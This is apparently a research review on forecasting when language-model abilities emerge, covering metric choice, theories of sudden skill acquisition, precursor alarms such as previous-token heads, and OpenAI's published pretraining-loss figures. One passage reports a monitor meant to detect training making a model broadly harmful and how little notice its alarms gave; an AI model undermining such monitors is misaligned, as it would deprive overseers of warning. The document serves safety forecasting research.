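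BLEU and ROUGE are poor choices as smooth metrics because both can change sharply. BLEU multiplies the model's success rates at matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so a zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a three-word answer that is identical to its target but scores zero because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%, as did the version of ROUGE that BIG-bench uses. Their objection does not apply to BLEURT.

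A kink in loss is harder to dismiss, because the mirage argument assumes that loss is smooth. Wei plots loss for a task that involves converting text to or from the phonetic alphabet, and the curve has a large kink that the earlier points do not suggest. He also shows that the jump in arithmetic performance between 7 and 13 billion parameters remains on a linear axis, in response to critics who blamed the charts' logarithmic axes.

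Wu and Lo made the largest comparison, with 56 models. Their graded score is a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the right option's share of the probability. Under this score, performance on one BIG-bench task, Persian-QA, became smooth, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, likewise found that MMLU performance stayed at chance under graded metrics until pretraining loss fell below a certain value.

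Du and colleagues also explain how the ordinary Brier score can mislead. On a question with four options, the score is the sum of the squared errors on all four, and lower is better. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. A model that puts 70% on a randomly chosen option and 10% on each of the others is right just as often, a quarter of the time, but its average score is 1.02. If larger models merely become less confident in their guesses, the Brier score will improve from 1.02 to 0.75 without the models learning anything about the subject. Smooth improvement in scores above 0.75 is therefore no evidence of a growing ability.

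Hu and colleagues found departures from the formula even when they could measure tiny success rates. If −ln(score) is proportional to loss, and loss follows a power law in model size, a plot of log(−ln(score)) against log(model size) should be a straight line. They checked this on eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five, the line bent because success grew faster with model size than the formula predicts. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge.

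Needing many correct steps does not explain the bend. Hu and colleagues prove that if the steps improve at different rates, each following the power law, the line bends the other way, because the easy steps bring quick gains at first and the hardest step limits progress later. Their evidence is thin, with 20 questions per task and no model larger than 2.4 billion parameters. Still, a forecaster who fitted the straight line to the small models on these tasks would have expected the ability later than it came, which is a worse error for a dangerous ability than expecting it too early.

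*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, cites sharp transitions in graded metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not others. That seems right. The 2023 paper showed that exact match and multiple-choice grade are unreliable evidence of sudden change, but it did not show that sudden change never happens.

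### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

A year later, Schaeffer worked with a different group and reached a less optimistic result. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) asked why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast when loss changes regularly with scale. They tested five families of open models, none with more than 13 billion parameters, on twelve benchmarks, and traced each question through the calculation that turns probabilities into a score.

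The calculation begins with the probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it could possibly write next. The evaluator divides this by the total probability on all the options offered, which gives the correct option's share. The model gets the mark if that share is the largest. For every question, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how closely the result of each step followed training compute across the models in a family, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect match. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they found:

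| Quantity | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct option | about 90% |
| Correct option's share among the options offered | about 40% |
| Brier score | about the same as the share |
| Right or wrong | lower still |

Most of the loss in predictability happens when the calculation includes the wrong options. Suppose the model gives the correct option a 40% probability. Its answer is marked correct if the other three options have 20% each, but wrong if one of them has 50%. Even a perfect forecast of the 40% is therefore not enough to predict the mark.

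The probabilities of the wrong options also change with scale, usually in the same direction as that of the right one. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 3.9 to 3.2, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

A bigger benchmark does not solve this, because such shifts do not cancel out over thousands of questions as random errors do in an average. A shift affects the mark only if it moves a wrong option's probability past the right one's, and that depends on how close the two were on that question. The average probability on wrong options is therefore a poor predictor of the score.

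The finding qualifies the case for forecasting with continuous metrics like the Brier score, which seemed the natural choice after the 2023 paper because the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps. The Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. On individual questions, it tracks compute better than right-or-wrong scoring does, but no better than the correct option's share of the probability, and much less closely than the log-probability. It can smooth a benchmark's overall curve without restoring the close relationship with compute that is lost when the wrong options are included.

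An evaluator who wants a quantity that changes regularly with scale should therefore record the probability of the correct answer before comparing it with the alternatives. To forecast the score from it, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to the probability of each wrong option on each question. Their plots are somewhat encouraging because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together. But for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varies by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers leave open whether anyone could extrapolate such trends accurately.

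## Theories of how loss can fall smoothly while skills appear suddenly

The argument that emergent abilities are a mirage assumes that the loss behind a score falls smoothly. Scaling laws, however, describe average loss, which can fall smoothly despite many abrupt changes if each is small and they happen at different times. Several theories use this to explain how individual skills could appear suddenly while total loss falls steadily, so both sides of the dispute could be right. The theories differ in what an evaluator could measure before a skill appears.

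### Many small steps

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, make three assumptions. Predicting text takes a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a model either has each one or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the *k*-th most used skill matters on a share of tokens

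$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that every skill saves the same amount of loss wherever it applies. A model with the first *n* skills still makes the errors that all the others would prevent, and adding up their frequencies gives

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is the loss that would remain if the model had every skill. This is a power law built entirely out of steps. The curve looks smooth because each new skill removes only about α/*n* of the remaining loss. If α is 0.4, the 11th skill removes about 4% of it and the 1,001st removes 0.04%. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to model size, and the usual scaling law follows.

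Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had to learn 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the answer depends on whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Finding only two of the three positions doesn't help. Some puzzles came up much more often than others, following a power law. Loss on each puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, usually earlier for more common puzzles, and the average loss over all the puzzles fell as a power law.

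The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the open Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. They attribute this to several skills contributing to the same prediction. That explanation is hard to refute, because gradual improvement on any token fits the theory if enough skills contribute. They say the assumption that skills are discrete is probably their riskiest, and concede that a smooth underlying process may be a simpler explanation.

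They suggest training each model size several times with different random seeds, to see whether the sudden drops remain when the runs are averaged. But a later paper, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), reports that in Pythia models emergence varies randomly between seeds and between training steps. If the timing varies between runs, the average will look smooth even when every run has a sudden drop, so researchers would have to examine each run separately.

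### A skill too rare to show in the average

As the example of three-digit sums showed, learning a rare skill barely moves average loss. If the skill matters on one token in a million and saves 5 units of loss there, the average falls by 0.000005. For comparison, Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use this scaling law, fitted to the Chinchilla models:

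$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.86 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying both by ten lowers the loss to 1.73, a drop about 25,000 times as large as the one from the rare skill. Even perfect measurements of average loss would not reveal the skill, because the model is learning so much else at the same time.

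An evaluator who collected a hundred passages in which the skill matters would see the change at once, because loss on those passages would fall by 5. But under the strict quantization model, loss on those passages stays flat until the skill arrives, so it gives no advance warning. The puzzle experiment is slightly more encouraging, because loss on each puzzle fell along an S-shaped curve, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a solvable version of the theory with the same property. Testing early in the fall would give an evaluator a short warning.

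Tasks that draw on several skills can give more warning than tasks that need only one. If the skills are far apart when ranked by how often they are used, performance on the task improves gradually as models grow. If they are close together, performance jumps, as it does on a single-skill task.

Michaud and colleagues propose estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text, as another source of warning. On their assumptions, and with α at about 0.083, as in Pythia, learning a skill ten times rarer than the rarest one a model already has takes about 8.4 times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so it would have to grow about 84-fold, which would take nearly three years if compute grew fivefold a year.

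That would be a long lead time, but several things could shorten it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps, so a forecast based on frequency may put a rare skill too late. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the same theory to derive that a more expressive network design can learn more skills on the same budget. According to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), however, repeating old text does not add rare skills. The largest difficulty is knowing what to count in practice. Someone can count how often a training set contains sums, but the equivalent for finding an unknown flaw in a server is much less clear.

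*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) revises the theory so that when a skill arrives depends on its difficulty as well as its frequency. The paper derives that the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, where difficulty depends on what the network already knows. On 64 puzzles of equal difficulty, the more frequent ones tended to be learned first (a rank correlation of −0.80). But a hard skill can become easy once the network has learned something it builds on, and may then arrive much sooner than its frequency suggests.

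### Skills made of other skills

Most tasks that worry safety researchers require many skills at once. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how image generators trained on coloured shapes combine skills. They asked for a small blue triangle, a combination missing from the training data, and multiplied the probabilities that the shape, size and colour were right. The product stayed low until the generator learned to change colours, the last of the three skills, and then jumped. The average of the three probabilities rose smoothly, which gave a misleading impression of steady progress.

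The arithmetic resembles that of exact match, with skills in place of tokens. Okawa and colleagues assume that a model has a fixed chance *p* of learning each part at every training step, independently of the others, and never forgets it. The chance that it has all *n* parts after *t* steps is then

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If *p* is 1%, the formula gives these times:

| Parts needed | Steps to a 10% chance | Steps to a 50% chance | Steps to a 90% chance |
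|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
| 4 | 82 | 183 | 363 |
| 16 | 200 | 314 | 500 |

A model's chance of having a one-part skill rises from 10% to 90% over a 22-fold increase in training, while for a 16-part skill the same rise takes only a 2.5-fold increase. The 16-part skill therefore looks far more abrupt on the logarithmic axis of most emergence charts, but it also gives much better warning if its parts are tested separately. At step 69, a model has on average half of the 16 parts, but its chance of having all of them is about 1 in 65,000. Testing the parts would show this progress 245 steps before that chance reaches 50%, at a point when testing only the whole task would show none.

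This warning works only if the model learns the parts first and can combine them without further learning. A model that had every part and still failed, or that succeeded without the parts, would count against the theory. Okawa and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to large generative models.

Minniti and colleagues trained a network on tasks that each combined two odd-or-even puzzles. On one of these tasks, loss fell to a plateau when the network learned the first part, then fell again when it learned the second, so the plateau was a sign that the network had learned half the task. In another experiment, they changed how often the network practised the combined tasks. The network learned the parts first when the combined tasks came up 1.1 times as often as their parts, but at five times as often it learned most of the combined tasks first, apparently through direct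 shortcuts. If large models behave the same way, heavy training on a complete task could remove the warning that its parts would have given. Minniti and colleagues have not tested their theory on natural language.

Arora and Goyal assume that understanding a short passage takes a random combination of several skills, and that a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions about the passage track its excess loss. Excess loss is the part that better prediction could remove, which in the formula above is everything beyond 1.61, the minimum set by the unpredictability of language. A small change in loss can therefore matter a lot. A fall from 1.86 to 1.73 is only 7%, but it roughly halves the excess.

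Arora and Goyal prove that when excess loss halves, a model becomes at least as good at most pairs of skills as it previously was at single skills. After another halving, it is at least that good at most groups of four. Each halving takes about ten times the parameters and ten times the text, or a hundred times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes almost three years. The theorem gives only a minimum level of ability, and real models may learn to combine skills sooner, so a safety team can use it to estimate the latest an ability will arrive but not the earliest.

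The theory also predicts that models will be able to combine skills in ways they have never seen in training. With 10,000 skills there are about 10¹⁶ sequences of four, far more than the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a large training set. Removing every example of a dangerous combination from the training text might therefore not stop a model from acquiring it, and nobody could test all the combinations.

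Arora and Goyal call the improvement "slow emergence" because competence, the share of questions a model gets right, rises gradually. Their theory would be refuted by a model that halved its predecessor's excess loss but handled pairs of skills worse than the predecessor handled single skills. Their guarantees cover most combinations of skills in text like the training text, but the theory cannot predict how fast loss falls within a specialised field such as science or coding. This is a serious gap because the abilities developers most want to forecast belong to such fields.

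### When scattered facts join up

Sudden change can also come from the way pieces of knowledge connect. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, borrow a theory from physics about how networks become connected. Suppose a model reads sentences that link people and things to properties, such as a man who walks or a telephone that rings. While the links are few, they form small, separate clusters. Past a critical number, a large cluster forms, and the model can infer that a lawyer is able to walk even if no sentence mentions it. With *E* entities and *K* properties, the critical number of links is about

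$$\sqrt{E \times K}$$

For 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 links out of a possible 162,000.

Lubana and colleagues trained small language models on an artificial language with ten groups of this size. The models learned grammar within about 100 training steps, and which subjects, verbs and objects go together at about 1,000. Their ability to unscramble shuffled sentences, a standard example of emergence, jumped soon afterwards. Loss also dropped sharply at these points, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. Tests of grammar and of which words go together would have given advance warning of the jump.

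The theory predicted that the training models need before they start to generalise about properties would grow with the square root of the number of properties. This prediction could easily have failed, but it was correct. The training needed for unscrambling, however, grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5, which Lubana and colleagues cannot explain, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of entities. At an exponent of 1.5, four times as many properties would require eight times as much training, whereas the theory implies only twice as much. A forecaster relying on the theory would therefore have expected unscrambling too early. Applying the theory to a real language model would be much harder, since nobody has a list of all the entities and properties in its training text.

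Other graph models also produce abrupt change. In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), a language model can perform a task once a path connects every pair of skills that the task requires. If advanced skills build on basic ones, the ability to perform the task appears at a sharp threshold. Theories that tie skills directly to pieces of text predict only gradual improvement.

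### Whether the parts come first in language models

The theories of combination offer the most hope of early warning. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the central prediction of these theories on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 versions of each model saved during training. The tests covered 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals, and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

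In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task appeared no earlier than its parts. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3. These results support the theories as a description of what usually happens, but an evaluator relying on the parts would have had incomplete warning in the other 22 cases (29%). The 54 may also include ties, in which the composite task and a part appeared in the same saved version, so that part provided no advance warning.

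The order in which tasks appeared was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. That could help an evaluator judge how far along this sequence a new model is, but only for skills that some earlier model has already learned. Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks from tasks with similar internal representations, and explained 68–84% of the variation. These predictions were not forecasts of later performance, because they used the other tasks' scores from the same point in training and representations from prompts that the model already answered correctly. When they used only simple tasks, the average error grew by 13.5 percentage points, which suggests that tests of individual skills miss part of what is involved in combining them.

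The hardest case for an evaluator combines two of the theories. Suppose a dangerous task needs 16 skills, and a model has all but one, a rare skill that it will learn in a single step. Testing each skill separately would show that only one is missing, which is a good reason to prepare. But loss on that skill would stay flat until the model learned it, and evaluators could only roughly estimate when that would happen from how often the skill appears in the training text.

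## Experiments on small models that learn a skill suddenly

While the loss on a skill stays flat, the network's parameters are still changing, and some of those changes might be early signs of the skill. Researchers look for these signs in models small enough to train hundreds of times and then examine part by part.

### What changes inside the network before the jump

The best-known sudden change in small models is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of all divisions modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round, like hours on a clock) and tested it on the other half. Within 1,000 steps (parameter updates), it got nearly all the training examples right. Accuracy on the held-back half barely changed for 100,000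 steps and took almost a million to become near perfect. Loss on that half was misleading because it got worse from about step 100 to step 100,000.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a measure that began to improve before performance on unseen examples did. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113 and worked out how the finished network did it. It converts each number into rotations around a circle, combines the rotations and reads off the sum, using only five frequencies. The researchers then measured how well the network would have done earlier in training using those five frequencies alone. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the training data. Loss on unseen sums dropped suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as training removed the memorised answers. The rule had therefore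 been forming for about 8,000 passes before the sudden drop. But the researchers knew which frequencies to track only because they had studied the finished network, and they say that their measures cannot predict when the drop will come.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied odd-or-even puzzles like those in the experiments on discrete skills. Networks did no better than chance for most of their training, then quickly reached perfect accuracy. They had been gradually strengthening their connections to the input positions that determined the answer. If training were a blind search for those positions, a few of the million runs would have succeeded early by luck, but none did. A simple measure, the largest change in any connection since the start of training, rose steadily while the error rate stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the researchers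 trained a network on random noise.

Language models also change suddenly during training, when they form induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" occurs in a text and "Ada" comes up again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that these heads form within a short window, when a model has trained on between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, models become much better at using context. Loss at the 500th token of a passage is less than 0.15 lower than at the 50th before the window, and about 0.4 lower after it. The change is large enough to show as a small bump in average loss.

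Induction heads form at the same time as the ability, so they can't be used to predict it. But each one relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds information about the preceding token to each token. Standard one-layer models never form induction heads. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a head could use the previous token without relying on an earlier layer, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier in training. The previous-token head is therefore a natural candidate for a precursor.

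Almost all the evidence that internal changes come first is retrospective, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers study a finished mechanism and then look for traces of it earlier in training.

### Skills that only some runs learn

Forecasters also have to deal with chance. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same small model with many random seeds, the results often fell into two clusters. In one experiment, they trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks did well on the longer sums and others failed almost completely.

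The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones. A researcher who trains one network at each size is likely to see that jump. The average over all seeds rises fairly smoothly and does not show that the runs fall into two clusters.

Averages can also show patterns that hardly any individual network follows. In a counting experiment, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks became wider because the number of successful runs changed. Accuracy among the successful runs improved throughout. In a grammar experiment, average accuracy jumped from near 0 to 80% when helpful sentences made up 10% of one part of the training data. At that point, some networks scored 0 and others scored 80–100%.

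The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. They also appeared in a real language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers reset its final layer 80 times with different random values and retrained it on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. One cluster scored near zero and the other 25% or more, while a model three times the size consistently scored around the level of guessing or better. The MMLU result is weaker evidence about sudden gains in knowledge, because the networks in the low cluster had not learned the multiple-choice format.

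The share of successful seeds could serve as a precursor. In the addition experiment, highly successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Suppose 20% of runs at some size learn a dangerous skill. A developer who trains one model of that size has an 80% chance of missing the skill, but one who trains ten has an 11% chance. Developers can afford such repeats only for small models, so they still could not tell which cluster the next large model would fall into.

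### Forecasting when a skill will arrive

Induction heads are much more regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of tokens *N* that a model has read when they form:

$$N = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

*B* is the number of passages the model processes before each update, and *C* is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Its results correlated with the observed values at 0.986. The formula omits model size because it made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. A developer can therefore make this forecast before training starts.

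Results from simpler settings may not transfer to models trained on ordinary text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a minimal version of the task, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the passage length. But in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained on ordinary text, the heads formed after fewer updates when passages were longer.

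The formula gives the same answer for every run of a given recipe. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast each run separately and score the forecasts. Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the seed. Each token in the language depends on the one before it, and some stretches of text repeat, so a model can predict better by learning to copy. Howe counted the skill as present once copying lowered the model's loss by at least 2 units in two tests in a row. That happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

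The alarm sounded when a score for the previous-token head passed 0.10. Runs with earlier alarms learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of training. For comparison, Howe also tested an alarm that sounded when training loss fell below a threshold, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. Its rank correlation was the same, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it sounded after the model had learned to copy.

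These results are compatible because rank correlation measures only whether the alarms come in the right order. An alarm that sounded just as each model learned the skill would rank the runs perfectly but give no advance warning. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms by rank correlation alone, and reports that this was a mistake. Small early improvements in copying did not help predict when a model would learn the skill (rank correlation −0.03).

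Howe then fixed the rule in a public record before training any new models. The rule predicted that the skill would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It appeared within that range in all ten runs of a wider model trained on text with less repetition, and in nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

A cruder forecast would also have done reasonably well on the original 30 runs. Before training began, someone who knew that this recipe usually produces the skill at about step 6,500 could have predicted that step and been wrong by at most 900 steps. In this case, watching the previous-token head gives a more precise forecast but less notice. The gain in precision would be greater for skills whose timing varies more between runs.

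### Why false alarms need runs in which the skill never forms

All 30 models learned to copy, so no alarm on those runs could have been false. A rule that raised an alarm at step 5,000 regardless of the model would have given at least 650 steps of notice in every run. A researcher needs runs in which the model never learns the skill to show that such a rule gives false alarms.

Howe made such runs deliberately. Ten used the same language without the repetition, so the models had no reason to learn to copy, and five used one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads. Runs that had not learned the skill yet would not have been enough, because they might have learned it with more training, and then an alarm would have been correct.

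*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor meant to detect when further training is making a model broadly harmful. How well it performed depends heavily on how its alarms are counted. The false-positive rate was only 2%, and all five false positives came in runs that later crossed the danger threshold, so they were arguably early warnings. The monitor still gave little notice. Of 24 alarms, 4 came before the crossing, 16 came at the crossing and 4 came after it.

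An alarm also needs a time limit, since a warning that a skill will arrive eventually can never be proved wrong. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about warnings of tipping points in other complex systems, and adds that forecasters should weigh the consequences of acting on a false alarm against those of missing a real event. Howe's intervals provide a time limit, but the experiments do not address how to weigh these consequences.

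Howe's alarm did not go off in any of the 15 original blocked runs, but these runs were an easier test than intended. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition. It did not, because it had no other use in that language. Howe therefore designed a second language to try to trigger false alarms. In it, the next token depends on both the current token and the previous one, so the head is useful even to a model that never learns to copy. Howe also tested a combined rule, chosen in advance, that sounds the alarm only when the same test shows both that the head has formed and that copying has started to improve.

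| Alarm | False alarms without repetition, first language | False alarms in blocked runs, trap language |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head alone | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Head and early copying together | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In the trap language, the combined rule also put the ten successful runs in perfect order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. When several skills share a part, learning that part is poor evidence that a model will learn any particular one of them. An evaluator who tracks the parts of a dangerous skill would face the same problem, because some of those parts will have harmless uses and models will learn them anyway.

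The combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs across all the experiments. Howe calls the false-alarm rate certified, which is too strong, because a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in 33 runs.

Howe's earlier experiments on 466 grokking runs were less successful. On one set of arithmetic tasks, no alarm could keep false alarms below 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more signs of progress than successful ones did before their jump. On another set, a monitor gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice on ordinary runs but performed far worse when Howe changed the training method, because the change disrupted the features that had kept false alarms low. One alarm that initially gave 34,200 steps of notice failed when Howe tested it on new runs.

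### From small models to large ones

The fixed lead of about 975 steps also depended on the training recipe. Halving the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, made the lead 2.3 times as long, and halving the number of passages per update had almost the same effect. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the skill's arrival, with a median of 84%:

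$$t_{\text{arrival}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

Howe fixed a range of 1.11 to 1.36 for the multiplier and tested it at a new learning rate, where all five runs fell inside the range. The range covered every earlier run, so the test was not hard to pass. The narrower spread of the actual multipliers, from 1.16 to 1.23, is better evidence. Nobody knows why the fraction is so stable, or whether it would be the same for other skills.

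If it did hold for a large model, an alarm on day 50 of a training run would mean the skill was due around day 60. Ten days is enough time to pause the run, but not to build safeguards that take months. The forecast also covers only the model being trained. Developers often need to know what the next generation will be able to do, and none of Howe's experiments test that.

In larger public models, the previous-token head also forms before the models can copy well. Howe examined saved versions of five series of Pythia models. After about 1 billion tokens of training, the head had formed but the models could barely copy. By the next saved version, at about 2 billion, they copied well. Two generations of AllenAI's OLMo models also formed the head first. But all five Pythia series gained the skill at the same point, and each recipe had only one run, so we can't tell from these models whether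 the method works for individual runs.

Large developers would also need blocked runs of their own, and Howe suggests training models without the data that a skill requires. This is feasible well above the scale of Howe's experiments, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes models of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers filtered text on biological hazards from the training data. Finding the precursor is harder, because most of the abilities that worry developers have no known precursor. Howe knew which head to watch because researchers had already worked out how induction heads operate.

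## Pretraining loss as a predictor of skills

Few dangerous abilities have a known precursor like the previous-token head. But every pretraining run produces a loss figure, which developers can forecast fairly well before the run starts. If models gained each skill at a particular loss, developers could use the loss forecast to predict skills. The theories of scattered skills give one reason to doubt this, because learning a rare skill hardly lowers the average loss. Even so, models with the same loss might tend to have the same skills.

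### Equal loss and equal scores

Du and colleagues tested whether pretraining loss predicts skills in a 2024 paper. They trained about 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and ran 12 benchmarks on them. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and they also tested versions saved during training. When they plotted benchmark scores against loss, the results for all three sizes fell on almost the same curve.

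Models of different sizes can reach the same loss if they train on different amounts of text. Under the Chinchilla formula that Arora and Goyal use, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 after about 200 billion tokens, and one with 32 billion parameters reaches it after about 30 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula was fitted to different text. The result implies that the two models would score about the same, although one is 21 times the size of the other. Loss is the better predictor because it measures how much a model has learned, which depends on more than its size.

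On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and sets of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed. Graded scoring did not remove the threshold on MMLU. Du and colleagues therefore propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

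This definition connects a smooth fall in loss to a sudden gain in ability. Suppose a skill appears when loss falls to η, and loss depends on model size *N* as

$$L = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where *N*₀ and α are positive constants and *L*∞ is the lowest loss possible. Setting *L* equal to η gives the size of the first model with the skill:

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

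A developer who knew η could work this out before training the model. But Du and colleagues found the value of 2.2 from models with losses on both sides of it. If their best model had only reached 2.4, they would have had four flat lines, and could have concluded only that any threshold was below 2.4. It could have been 2.3 or 1.9, or there could have been no threshold.

The finding also applies only to models with the same training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and architecture. Developers often change all three from one generation of models to the next.

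### OpenAI's loss figures

Until November 2026, outsiders had few loss figures for leading models. Then Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, measured on held-out code from the company. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with the GPT-4.5 figure from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean probability the model gave the correct next token. The losses use the natural logarithm, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

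| Model or milestone | Log-perplexity | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Between the first ChatGPT and a model that could do groundbreaking mathematics, the average probability assigned to the correct next token rose by only ten percentage points. No one could infer mathematical ability from the step from 42% to 47% alone. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well it still correlates with perceived performance.

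Raschka would also like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so readers cannot tell how much of each fall came from extra compute and how much from better methods. The distinction matters for forecasting because a developer can plan how much compute its next model will use, but not when it will discover better methods.

Mowshowitz points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that the steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Tracking pretraining loss alone would therefore have given no warning of that progress.

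### The break in February 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because the second line is based on less than a year of models. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

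The choice of rate makes a large difference to lead time. Here is how long OpenAI would take to get from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki singled out:

| Assumed rate of fall | Per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2022–2025 | 0.022 | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| Average from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model | about 0.06 | 1 year | 1.4 years |
| As since February 2026 | 0.156 | 5 months | 6 months |

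A forecaster in January 2026 would have had good reason to use the first row. In November, OpenAI also had an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI may already have covered part of the distance.

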